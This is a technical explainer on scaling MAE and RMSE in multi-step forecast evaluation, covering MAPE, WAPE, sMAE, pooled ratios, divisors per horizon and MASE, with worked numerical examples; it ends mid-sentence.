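# Scaled MAE and RMSE in multi-step forecast evaluation, and what happens when the series approaches zero

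## Forecast errors, horizons and why errors are scaled

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with the values that later occurred. Two standard summary measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). Both are in the units of the series, such as boxes, euros or megawatts, so an MAE of 15 does not by itself show whether the forecasts were good. Forecasters therefore often divide the MAE or RMSE by the typical size of the series. The result, called a scaled MAE or scaled RMSE, can be read much like a percentage.

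The division is fairly harmless while the series stays far above zero. When the series is close to zero or crosses it, the scaled error can become enormous or meaningless, even though the forecasts are no worse than before.

### Errors, origins and horizons

Write $y_t$ for the value observed at time $t$ and $f_t$ for its forecast. The forecast error is

$$e_t = y_t - f_t,$$

so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, use this order of subtraction. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023), in their textbook chapter *Error measures*, subtract the other way round, because an over-forecast then has a positive error, which most people find more natural. The choice matters for measuring bias. It makes no difference to MAE or RMSE, which discard the sign.

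The forecast origin, $T$, is the last time point whose data the forecaster may use, and the horizon, $h$, is the number of steps from the origin to the time in question. A multi-step forecast covers $h = 1$ to $H$. The $H$ values that later occur form its test window, while everything up to the origin is in-sample. A retailer who forecasts January to June with data up to the end of December has December as the origin and a test window of six months. Over that window,

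$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |e_{T+h}|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} e_{T+h}^2}.$$

Suppose the retailer forecasts 100 units for each of four months and then sells 101, 97, 104 and 108. The errors are 1, −3, 4 and 8. Their absolute values add up to 16, so the MAE is 4. Their squares add up to 90, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 22.5 and the RMSE, its square root, is about 4.74. RMSE is never smaller than MAE. They are equal when all errors have the same absolute value, and RMSE reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{H}$ times MAE when only one of the $H$ forecasts is wrong.

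Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so it can change which forecast scores better. Kolassa and colleagues take ten months of demand that alternate between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 has an MAE of 1, and a zigzag forecast that is always half a unit too low has an MAE of 0.5. The zigzag forecast also has the lower MSE (0.25 against 1). Then they change one month's demand from 10 to 20 and keep both forecasts the same. The zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but its MSE is now higher (11.25 against 9).

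A useful average needs more than a handful of errors, and there are several places to get them. Rob Hyndman, a statistician at Monash University, set out three collection schemes in a 2006 article for *Foresight*, a journal for forecasting practitioners:

- One origin, many horizons. The retailer stops at December and forecasts each of the next six months. Near and distant months enter the same average, and an unlucky origin affects all six errors.
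- Many origins, one horizon. The retailer forecasts one month ahead from December, then one month ahead from January, and so on. The average then describes that horizon alone.
- Many series at one time. The retailer forecasts next month's sales for each of several thousand products. The errors may differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

Large evaluations usually average errors over horizons, rolling origins and series, the three dimensions listed in *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides from a forecasting workshop in Kigali. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a current example, a live benchmark for European power markets. The series are electricity price, wind generation, solar generation and total load in six market zones. On an ordinary day, each full entry forecasts the 96 quarter-hours of the following day for all 24 series, which makes 2,304 numbers,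 and it repeats this from a new origin the next day. Averaging over quarter-hours or days keeps the units intact, but averaging over series would add euros per megawatt-hour to megawatts.

Evaluators also choose the order of averaging. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that an evaluator can summarise each horizon separately before combining them, and can give some horizons more weight than others. A single MAE for "up to twelve months ahead" therefore depends on how much weight each month was given, which the figure alone doesn't show.

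### The median and the mean

The future value is uncertain, so even a forecaster who knows its whole probability distribution has to choose one number to report, and the best choice depends on the error measure.

The median of the outcome distribution minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it, so the expected error is lowest where half the probability lies on each side.

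The forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the future value. If $Y$ is the future value and $f$ the forecast, then $E(Y-f)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (E(Y)-f)^2$. The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when $f = E(Y)$.

Taking the square root of the MSE doesn't change how methods rank on a given set of errors, so ranking by RMSE on that set also favours forecasts of the mean. The mean and median coincide in a symmetric distribution, so it doesn't matter there which one a measure favours, but they can lie far apart in a skewed distribution. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots a series from a known log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail; the mean is about 4.5 and the median about 2.5.

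Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how misleading a ranking can be when the error measure doesn't match the quantity forecasters report. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and scored three imaginary forecasters. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and always reports the correct conditional mean, the "optimist" always says 5, and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, because the asset value is so skewed that its median is less than half its mean. A forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge but reports the median has an average absolute error of 0.86.

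Forecasters disagree about how much this matters outside simulations. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that matching the fitting criterion to the evaluation measure is impractical, since one forecast serves many uses, and that there was little evidence it would change how methods compare. A 2021 study by Koutsandreas and others, cited by Hewamalage and colleagues, similarly found that a wide variety of measures agreed on the best methods in large samples. But Hewamalage and colleagues also criticise machine-learning papers that compare methods by MAE after training only their own method on absolute error and the rivals on squared error. That comparison is unfair whatever the sample size. A large gap between two methods will probably survive a change of measure, but a small gap on skewed data may only reflect that one method reports medians and the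 other means. EnergyBench includes both kinds of method, and Genov and colleagues acknowledge that their MAE-based standings favour the median and publish an RMSE-based figure as well.

### Why raw averages mislead across series

MAE and RMSE can be compared directly when two methods forecast the same series over the same window. When they are averaged over several series, the series with the largest numbers can determine which method has the lower average error. Suppose a shop sells about 2,000 of product A and about 30 of product B each month, and tries two forecasting methods. The table gives invented MAEs, first with both products counted in single items and then with product A counted in dozens.

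| | MAE, product A | MAE, product B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, A in single items | 100 | 3 | 51.5 |
| Method 2, A in single items | 85 | 15 | 50.0 |
| Method 1, A in dozens | 8.3 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Method 2, A in dozens | 7.1 | 15 | 11.0 |

When sales are counted in single items, method 2 scores better, although its error on product B is five times as large as method 1's and amounts to half of that product's sales. If product A is counted in dozens instead, method 1 scores much better, even though the forecasts and sales are the same. The statistician Chris Chatfield's key requirement for any measure that combines series was that expressing one series in pounds instead of dollars should not affect the overall comparison. He made this point in a commentary printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply to their critics, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures*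 (1992). He found the MSE perfectly reasonable for a single series, but wrote that averaging raw MSEs over a group of series "can be disastrous".

The M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series of very different kinds and sizes. According to Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, Arnold Zellner claimed in 1986 that the Bayesian method was the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings. Armstrong and Collopy add that Fildes and Makridakis concluded the same year that good MSE performance in the competition came entirely from a small number of series because of scale.

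If the errors on one series are 100 times as large as those on another, the first series counts 100 times as much in an average of absolute errors and 10,000 times as much in an average of squared errors. An unscaled MAE therefore gives more weight to series with larger errors, as an unscaled RMSE does, but to a lesser degree.

Many experts shared Zellner's view. Armstrong and Collopy cite a 1982 survey that asked 145 forecasting experts which measures they preferred for generalising about the accuracy of methods. Practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure, and academics preferred it even more strongly.

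Armstrong and Collopy then tested how consistent rankings of methods are across samples of series. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, split each group into five subsamples of about 20, and ranked 11 methods on the annual subsamples and 13 on the quarterly ones. For each error measure they calculated the rank correlation between subsamples, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.20 for RMSE. For RMSE on forecasts eight quarters ahead it was −0.13, so the ranking from one subsample did not help predict the ranking in another. The average was 0.50 for the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the observed value, and 0.70 for a count of how often a method beat a no-change forecast. They calculated that, for annual series forecast one year ahead, an evaluator using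 RMSE would need 170 series to get the statistical significance that the count gives with 18.

These figures are strong evidence against using raw RMSE to choose methods from a small collection of mixed series, but they don't show how much of the problem is due to scale. RMSE was the only one of the six measures tested that kept the original units, and also the only one that squared the errors. The comparison didn't include an unscaled MAE or a scaled RMSE, either of which would have helped to separate the two effects. Chatfield's five series provide more direct evidence about scale.

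A raw average makes sense if every series is in euros and a lost euro matters equally in each, because the large series should then dominate. Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge this when they note that inventory losses depend on dollars of stock or lost sales, and that percentage errors have no obvious bearing on those losses. EnergyBench instead gives each series equal weight, so its standings measure performance "across forecasting problems rather than where most energy is at stake". Scaling always involves deciding which errors matter, even if nobody states the decision.

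### What scaling is for

People scale errors for at least three purposes, and a divisor that suits one may be wrong for another.

One purpose of scaling errors is to compare or combine series, as in the shop example. For this, the result must not depend on units, and no single series should dominate merely because its numbers are large.

Another reason to scale errors is to compare horizons. Within one series, errors at one month and at six months share a unit and can be compared directly, but the series may have changed size in between. For example, an ice-cream maker who forecasts from the end of March each year might sell about 50 crates in April, with an average error of 5, and about 200 in July, with an average error of 10. The July error is twice as large in crates but half as large as a share of sales (5% rather than 10%). Which measure the maker should care about depends on whether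 the cost of an error grows with the number of crates or with the share of sales.

The remaining purpose of scaling is to help a reader judge whether an error is large. Kolassa and colleagues observe that an MAE of 15 implies excellent forecasts if average demand is about 2,000, but suggests a series that is hard to forecast if average demand is 30. Comparing the error with average demand is a sensible first guess, but it can fail. If the product that sells 2,000 a month has never moved by more than five units from one month to the next, a forecaster who repeated last month's figure would never have missed by more than five at a horizon of one month. An MAE of 15 at that horizon is then poor, even though it is small relative to 2,000, because the series is easy to forecast.

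An evaluator with none of these purposes does not need to scale errors. When two methods forecast the same series over the same window, dividing both MAEs by the same positive number cannot change which is lower. *Forecast Quality* recommends plain MAE or RMSE unless the task calls for a scale-free measure. If it does, the main candidates for the divisor are the observed level of the series, the size of its past changes, and the error of a benchmark forecast.

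## Dividing an error by the level of the series

To divide an MAE or RMSE by the level of a series, meaning its typical size, an evaluator must choose which observations define that level. The common measures differ mainly in this choice, and their values for the same forecasts can differ by a factor of two.

### Where the level comes from

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) uses each observed value as the level for its own error:

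$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|e_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|}.$$

Many authors multiply the scaled error by 100 to express it as a percentage. Hewamalage and colleagues write that percentage errors were first used for inventory series with very high volumes and no gaps in demand, where a percentage loss was easy to communicate.

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) takes the level from the whole test window. It adds up the errors first and divides once:

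$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H}|e_{T+h}|}{\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}|}.$$

Dividing both sums by $H$ shows that this is the MAE over the mean absolute observed value.

Petropoulos and Kourentzes (2015), in *Forecast Combinations for Intermittent Demand*, took the level from the in-sample data instead. They compared forecasting methods on 3,810 stock items from the Royal Air Force, with six years of monthly demand as the history and the following year as the test window. Mean demand ran from 0.05 to 65 units a month, so a raw average of errors would mostly have described the busiest items. They therefore divided every error by the item's in-sample mean, $\bar{y}$. For a single series this gives

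$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t, \qquad \text{sMAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\bar{y}}, \qquad \text{sMSE} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\bar{y}^2}, \qquad \text{sRMSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\bar{y}}.$$

The sMSE divides by the squared mean because the MSE is in squared units. Petropoulos and Kourentzes averaged scaled absolute and scaled squared errors over all horizons and items. They did not report an sRMSE, but for one series it is the square root of the sMSE.

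The in-sample mean had a practical advantage on these data because it was never zero. For the least active item, demands came 21 months apart on average, so a 12-month test window could easily contain no demand, which would make the denominator of WAPE zero. The six-year history always contained some demand because Petropoulos and Kourentzes had excluded items with fewer than four non-zero demands.

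Evaluators of large datasets sometimes compute one level for the entire collection. Hewamalage and colleagues take two such measures, the normalised deviation (ND) and the normalised RMSE (NRMSE), from a 2020 paper by Salinas and others. With $i$ numbering the series and $n$ the total number of forecasts,

$$\text{ND} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{h}|e_{i,T+h}|}{\sum_{i}\sum_{h}|y_{i,T+h}|}, \qquad \text{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{h} e_{i,T+h}^2}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{h}|y_{i,T+h}|}.$$

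For a single series, ND is the same as WAPE.

For a single series and test window, WAPE and sMAE divide the MAE by a fixed number, so they rank methods exactly as the MAE does. MAPE divides each error by the actual value for that period. A method that is accurate in months when the series is low and poor in months when it is high can therefore have a better MAPE than another method but a worse MAE.

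### One set of forecasts, seven results

Suppose a shop sold 100, 120, 130 and 150 units of product A over the last four months, and 8, 14, 10 and 16 units of product B. The in-sample means are 125 and 12. The shop forecasts the next four months and then observes the following sales.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, observed | 100 | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| A, forecast | 120 | 180 | 200 | 260 |
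| B, observed | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| B, forecast | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

The errors for product A are −20, 20, 50 and −10, which give an MAE of 25, an MSE of 850 and an RMSE of 29.2. The errors for product B are −4, 2, −2 and 4, which give an MAE of 3, an MSE of 10 and an RMSE of 3.2. The last column of the next table shows the plain average of the two products' results, except for ND and NRMSE, which pool the products before dividing.

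| Measure | Source of the level | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | each observed value | 13.5% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
| WAPE | test window | 12.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| sMAE | in-sample data | 20.0% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| sMSE | in-sample data | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| sRMSE | in-sample data | 23.3% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| ND | both test windows | | | 13.3% |
| NRMSE | both test windows | | | 19.7% |

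MAPE, WAPE, sMAE and ND all start from the same eight absolute errors, yet the overall figure runs from 13.3% to 27.4%.

Part of the spread comes from growth. Product A sold 125 a month in the history and 200 a month in the test window, so its sMAE divides recent errors by an old, low level. For a series without negative values,

$$\text{sMAE} = \text{WAPE} \times \frac{\text{mean of the test window}}{\text{in-sample mean}}.$$

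For product A, the sMAE is 12.5% × 1.6 = 20%. Product B's level fell from 12 to 10 a month, so its sMAE is lower than its WAPE. The error for B is 2.4 times the error for A by WAPE, but only 1.25 times by sMAE.

The sMSE is a squared ratio, so a value of 0.054 means an sRMSE of 23.3%, not an error of about 5%. Averaging the two products' sRMSEs gives 24.8%, while taking the root of their average sMSE gives 24.9%. The difference is small here because the two sRMSEs are similar, and it grows as they move further apart.

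### The MAD/Mean ratio

Inventory planners often call the MAE the mean absolute deviation (MAD), and they divided it by mean demand before the name sMAE existed. Louie Ren and Peter Ren, in the title of a 2021 paper, credit this MAD/Mean ratio to Jim Hoover, whose article *Measuring Forecast Accuracy* appeared in the spring 2006 issue of Foresight. The issue had a special feature on accuracy measures for inventory control and intermittent demand, meaning demand with many zeros. MAPE is undefined if even one observed value is zero, so planners of slow-moving stock needed another measure. In the same feature, Hyndman proposed dividing instead by the in-sample error of a naive forecast (MASE).

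A year later Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*, explained that the ratio is itself a weighted mean of absolute percentage errors. The proof takes one line. If no observed value is zero, multiply and divide each absolute error by its own observed value:

$$\text{WAPE} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\frac{|e_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|}, \qquad w_h = \frac{|y_{T+h}|}{\sum_{k=1}^{H}|y_{T+k}|}.$$

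The weights are positive and add up to 1. MAPE gives every month the same weight, $1/H$, whereas WAPE weights each month by its share of total sales. In month 1, product B sold 4 units against a forecast of 8, an error of 100%. That month has a weight of 1/4 in B's MAPE, so it contributes 25 of the 41.25 percentage points. In the WAPE its weight is 4/40, so it contributes 10 of the 30 points.

The same algebra shows when the two measures agree. With the covariance taken over the $H$ points of the test window,

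$$\text{WAPE} = \text{MAPE} + \frac{\text{Cov}\left(|y|,\ |e|/|y|\right)}{\text{mean of } |y|}.$$

If percentage errors are unrelated to the size of the observed value, the covariance is zero and MAPE equals WAPE. If errors stay at roughly the same number of units, percentage errors are larger in months with low values, so the covariance is negative and MAPE is higher than WAPE. Both products in the example show this second pattern.

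Percentage error is undefined when the observed value is zero, but WAPE still counts the absolute error in its numerator. WAPE is undefined only if every observation in the test window is zero, although it can become unstable when their sum is close to zero. According to Kolassa and Schütz, the ratio's advantages include suitability for intermittent and near-zero demand, usefulness in inventory decisions, and a lack of bias in selecting methods. The last advantage holds only relative to MAPE, because the numerator is still an MAE and therefore favours forecasts of the median.

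The identity requires the errors and the level to come from the same observations. An sMAE also divides an MAD by a mean, but the corresponding weights add up to the test-window mean divided by the in-sample mean, instead of 1. For product A, that ratio is 1.6. Its four percentage errors are 20%, 10%, 20% and 4%, and its sMAE is 20%. An average that gave weight to all four errors would be below 20%. Modern Forecasting's blog post *Are you sure you’re precise?* interprets sMAE as a mean percentage error relative to the mean of the series, which is fine as long as the reader remembers that this mean is historical.

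### Pooling series or averaging their ratios

With several series, an evaluator can average the WAPEs of the individual series or divide the total absolute error by the total of the observed values. In the example, the average was 21.3% and the pooled ratio was 13.3%. The weighted-mean identity applies to series as it does to months, so the pooled ratio is a mean of the per-series WAPEs, weighted by each series' share of total volume. Product A accounts for 800 of the 840 units sold, so the pooled ratio is close to its WAPE of 12.5%.

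The choice can change which method ranks first. The next table gives WAPEs for the two methods in the earlier shop example, where one product sells about 2,000 a month and the other about 30.

| | WAPE, large product | WAPE, small product | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 5.07% |
| Method 2 | 4.3% | 50.0% | 27.1% | 4.93% |

Method 2 does slightly better on the pooled ratio and much worse on the average. If every series has the same number of forecasts, the pooled ratio divides each method's raw average MAE by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change and large series still dominate. The division only expresses the error as a share of volume. NRMSE gives large series even more weight. In the worked example, product A accounts for 89% of the absolute error in ND and 99% of the squared error in NRMSE.

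In *Phorecaster 365*, a design for a pharmaceutical sales-forecasting system, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) ask for both an average over series and pooled WAPE. The average describes a typical series, and pooled WAPE gives total absolute error relative to total volume. A planner responsible for each product separately needs the average, while a warehouse manager with a fixed number of pallet spaces may care more about pooled WAPE.

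Volume does not always reflect importance. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that a high-volume medicine is not necessarily the most important one for continuity of service, and that adding up packs of different medicines is only a reporting convention. A WAPE pooled across medicines relies on that convention. If money matters most, an evaluator can convert errors and sales to euros before pooling, which gives more weight to expensive products that sell slowly.

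A plain average of per-series WAPEs gives a product that sells four units in the test window the same weight as one that sells four thousand, and one bad forecast for the smaller product can produce a WAPE of several hundred per cent. Publishing the per-series values, or at least their distribution, lets readers see whether a few small series are inflating the average.

### One name, several divisors

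Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Petropoulos and Kourentzes use "scaled error" for an error divided by the in-sample mean, while Hyndman and Koehler use it for an error divided by the average in-sample error of a naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues note the overlap and group the Petropoulos and Kourentzes measures with percentage errors because the divisor is an observed level. They also reserve "WAPE" for a single series and use "ND" for the pooled version, which Kazemzadeh and Naderi call WAPE.

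"Normalised RMSE" (NRMSE) is more ambiguous still, because it can mean the RMSE divided by the mean, the range (the maximum minus the minimum) or the standard deviation. Over product A's test window, the mean is 200, the range 150 and the standard deviation 61.2. The RMSE of 29.2 then becomes 14.6%, 19.4% or 47.6%, and a paper could report any of these as the NRMSE.

Dividing the RMSE by the standard deviation of the observed values gives what Hewamalage and colleagues list as the root relative squared error (RSE). It measures the error relative to the variation in the series and does not depend on the level. A flat forecast at the mean of the observed values has an RSE of 1. For a series that stays between 1,000 and 1,010, a forecast can have a tiny RMSE relative to the mean and an RSE above 1.

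### Changing the unit

A level-scaled error should not depend on whether the shop counts in single items or dozens. Changing the unit multiplies every observation and every forecast by a constant $c$. The errors, the MAE, the RMSE and the level are then also multiplied by $c$, so $c$ cancels in MAPE, WAPE, sMAE and sRMSE. In sMSE, the mean squared error and the squared level are both multiplied by $c^2$, which cancels too.

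ND and NRMSE are unaffected by a change of units only if all series change units together. If the shop counts product A in dozens and leaves product B in single items, A's total error falls to 8.3 and its total sales to 66.7. The ND then rises from 13.3% to 19.1%, although neither the forecasts nor the sales have changed. An average of per-series WAPEs stays at 21.3%. It therefore meets Chatfield's requirement that a change of currency in one series should not change the overall comparison. The pooled ratio does not meet this requirement, unless the series share a unit that makes their sum meaningful.

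One formula in the catalogue compiled by Hewamalage and colleagues fails even for a single series. The preprint gives the weighted root mean squared percentage error (WRMSPE) as

$$\text{WRMSPE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{h} e_{T+h}^2}{\sum_{h}|y_{T+h}|}}.$$

Multiplying the series by $c$ multiplies the numerator under the square root by $c^2$ and the denominator by $c$, so the result is multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$. For product A, it is 2.06 in single items and 0.60 in dozens. In the journal version, Hewamalage and colleagues divide both sums by the number of steps in the horizon, but the two factors cancel, so the result still depends on the unit. Taking the root of the mean squared error before dividing by the mean absolute value of the series removes this dependence and gives 14.6% in either unit.

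### A meaningful zero

A change of scale that moves the zero, unlike multiplication by a constant, can invalidate a comparison of level-scaled errors. Armstrong and Collopy limit MAPE to ratio-scaled data, which have a meaningful zero, so a value of 20 is twice a value of 10. The same condition applies to every measure that divides by the level.

Temperature shows why. A one-degree error is the same size in Celsius and in kelvin, but the kelvin reading is higher by 273.15. Take two invented towns:

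| | Mean temperature | MAE | MAE / mean, Celsius | MAE / mean, kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool town | 5 °C | 1 degree | 20% | 0.36% |
| Warm town | 25 °C | 2 degrees | 8% | 0.67% |

The warm town appears to have the better forecasts in Celsius, but the cool town does in kelvin. Changing the scale can also reverse the MAPE ranking of two methods at a single place. Suppose the temperature is 2 °C on one day and 20 °C on another. The first method misses by 1 degree on the colder day and 4 degrees on the warmer day, while the second misses by 2 degrees on both. The first method's MAPE is lower in Celsius (35% against 55%) but higher in kelvin (0.86% against 0.70%).

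Percentage errors are well defined for temperatures in kelvin, because the scale has a true zero. They are still not much use for weather forecasts, because people don't judge those errors relative to absolute zero. A level-scaled error is informative when errors of the same percentage matter about equally at different levels. That is often plausible for sales or passenger numbers but rarely for temperature, where the MAE in degrees is already easy to understand.

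Subtracting a constant during data preparation shifts the zero of the series, as converting from kelvin to Celsius does. If an analyst subtracts the mean from a sales series, zero no longer means no sales, and percentages of the transformed values have no commercial meaning. Adding the mean back to the observations and the forecasts before scoring restores the original zero.

Some series have a meaningful zero but can still take negative values. Kazemzadeh and Naderi keep gross sales, returns and net sales separate, partly because net sales can be negative when customers return more than they buy. For such a series, the scaled error depends on whether the divisor is the mean or the mean absolute value. Net sales of 50, −40, 30 and −20 have a mean of 5 and a mean absolute value of 35, so an sMAE that divides by the mean is seven times as large as one that divides by the mean absolute value.

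### A stable mean

The level also has to represent the months in which the errors occurred. In his own article in the 2006 *Foresight* issue, Hyndman objected that the MAD/Mean ratio assumes a mean that is stable over time, and that trend and seasonality break that assumption.

When a series has a trend, its sMAE depends on how far back the records go. Suppose sales rise by 10 units every month, from 10 in the first month to 240 in the twenty-fourth, and the next forecasts miss by 10 units on average. The in-sample mean is 125, so the sMAE is 8%. If the records cover only the second year, the mean is 185 and the sMAE is 5.4%. The same error is 4% of next month's sales of 250. According to Modern Forecasting, sMAE may be acceptable for a series with a steady level, but on a trending series its value can change dramatically as new data arrive.

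Seasonality distorts an in-sample mean less when the mean covers whole years. If an ice-cream maker's sales history runs for 18 months and includes two summers but only one winter, its mean will overstate the level of sales. Trimming the history to 12 months fixes that.

Hewamalage and colleagues explain that seasonality and trend call for different divisors. In a seasonal series, dividing each error by its own observed value understates errors at the peaks and overstates them in the troughs. Dividing by a level averaged over many months avoids this, but if the series has a trend or a sudden shift, that average may not fit any individual month well. They cite Chen and others (2017), who for that reason prefer a separate divisor for each time step. No level is fully satisfactory for a series with both strong seasonality and strong growth.

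The usual defence of level scaling is that many demand series have neither trend nor seasonality. Hyndman himself granted that intermittent demand is often quite stable, and planners adopted the MAD/Mean ratio for intermittent demand. The Royal Air Force study offers some support, because Petropoulos and Kourentzes repeated their comparison with only the first three years as history and reached the same conclusions about the methods' relative performance. The shorter history changed both the scaling and the forecasts, so the repeat did not test the divisor alone. Still, an unstable in-sample mean could easily have reordered the methods by changing how much each item counted.

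Stability is also easy to check after the fact by dividing the mean of the test window by the in-sample mean. When no values are negative, sMAE equals WAPE multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the old level still fits. Product A's ratio of 1.6 means that more than a third of its 20% sMAE comes from growth in sales since the history ended.

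## What scaling does to comparisons across horizons

The level of a series can change from one horizon to the next, so the evaluator of a multi-step forecast has to choose which level to divide the errors by. The evaluator can divide the errors at all horizons by the same level, or divide the errors at each horizon by the level observed there. Both choices give percentages, but they can rank two forecasting methods in opposite orders.

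### One divisor, or one for each horizon

Suppose a forecaster issues forecasts from many origins. Horizon $h$ then has its own set of errors, with mean absolute value $\text{MAE}_h$, and its own set of observed values, with mean absolute value $L_h$. If $L$ is a single level for all horizons, the two designs give

$$\text{common} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\text{MAE}_h}{L}, \qquad \text{separate} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\text{MAE}_h}{L_h}.$$

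In the next table, the level is 100 at horizon 1 and 10 at horizon 2, and the common divisor is their mean, 55.

| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Method A, MAE | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Method B, MAE | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Method A, separate divisors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Method B, separate divisors | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Method A, common divisor | 18.2% | 1.8% | 10% |
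| Method B, common divisor | 3.6% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

Method B is better at horizon 1 and method A at horizon 2, whichever divisor the evaluator uses. Only the ranking by average error depends on the divisor. A common divisor weights every unit of error equally, so it keeps the order of the plain MAE and puts method B ahead. Separate divisors give a unit of error at horizon 2 ten times the weight of one at horizon 1, so method B's error of 4 at horizon 2 puts method A ahead. If the level at horizon 2 were closer to zero, that one scaled error could outweigh the errors at any number of other horizons.

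Using the same divisor at every horizon therefore suits a user whose costs grow with the number of units missed, while a user whose costs grow with the share of sales missed is better served by a separate divisor for each horizon.

The choice of divisor often makes little difference. A retailer who forecasts the next 12 months from every month of a year covers each calendar month once at each horizon, so the levels $L_h$ are nearly equal unless the series is growing. If it grows by 2% a month, the level at horizon 12 is 24% higher than at horizon 1, and separate divisors reduce the longest-horizon error by about a fifth relative to the shortest.

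The level of the series differs most between horizons when all the origins fall at the same point in a cycle. The ice-cream maker who always forecasts from the end of March forecasts July only at horizon 4. Entrants in EnergyBench forecast one day at a time, so each step always falls at the same time of day. At some steps, solar generation is always zero because it is night.

A common divisor also has to stay the same from origin to origin. If an evaluator recomputes the in-sample mean at every origin, and it is 50 at the first and 100 at a later one, a miss of 10 counts as 20% and then as 10%. This favours whichever method did better early on. Using the first origin's mean throughout avoids the problem.

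### Errors grow with the horizon

Dividing by the level does not make a forecast for next year as easy as one for next month. A random walk shows how large the difference can be. Each value of a random walk is the previous value plus an independent step with mean zero. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value, so its error at horizon $h$ is the sum of the $h$ steps taken since the origin. The variances of independent steps add up, which makes the standard deviation of the error $\sqrt{h}$ times that of a single step. If the steps are normally distributed, their sum is normal too, and the expected absolute value of a normal error with mean zero is always about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Therefore

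$$\text{MAE}_h = \sqrt{h}\times\text{MAE}_1.$$

Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos give the square-root rule for the standard deviation of naive forecasts in *3.5 Prediction intervals*, a section of their forecasting textbook. For forecasts that repeat the historical mean, their formula is $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+1/T}$, which doesn't depend on $h$. So errors grow with the horizon when a series wanders, but not when it fluctuates independently around a fixed mean.

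The table applies the rule to a random walk at a level of about 500 with a one-step MAE of 10.

| Horizon | MAE of the naive forecast | MAE / level | MAE / one-step MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 4.0% | 2.00 |
| 12 | 34.6 | 6.9% | 3.46 |
| Average over 1 to 12 | 24.4 | 4.9% | 2.44 |

The last column is approximately the MASE, which divides the MAE by the in-sample one-step error of the naive forecast. The naive forecast itself scores 2.44 here, although many users read a MASE above 1 as worse than naive. The score exceeds 1 because the divisor comes from an easier task, forecasting one month ahead. The naive forecast is also the best anyone could make here, since, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain, any method that beats it on a random walk does so by chance.

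The average also depends on how many months it covers. For the same random walk and the same naive forecast, the expected MASE is 1.81 over six months, 2.44 over twelve and 2.94 over eighteen. A score of 2.0 over six months is therefore worse than the naive forecast's, while a score of 2.3 over twelve is better. Level-scaled errors also change with the horizon, so the average of 4.9% over twelve months would be 3.6% over six.

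When Hyndman and Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, they plotted it separately at each horizon for four methods on the M3-competition data, using the same one-step divisor throughout. They wrote that a value of 2 indicates errors "about twice as large as the in-sample one-step forecast errors" of the naive method. This correctly describes the size of the errors, but it doesn't show whether the naive method would have done any better at the same horizon.

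When the divisor is the seasonal naive error instead, the growth comes in steps. If each value in a monthly series equals the value 12 months earlier plus an independent normal increment, the seasonal naive forecast uses the value from one year earlier at horizons 1 to 12 and from two years earlier at horizons 13 to 24. Its expected MASE is therefore 1 throughout the first year and 1.41 throughout the second.

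### Matching the benchmark to the horizon

For MASE, Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a remedy that they credit to Hyndman and Koehler, which is to compute the in-sample benchmark error over the same number of steps as the forecast. For the naive forecast, the divisor at horizon $h$ becomes

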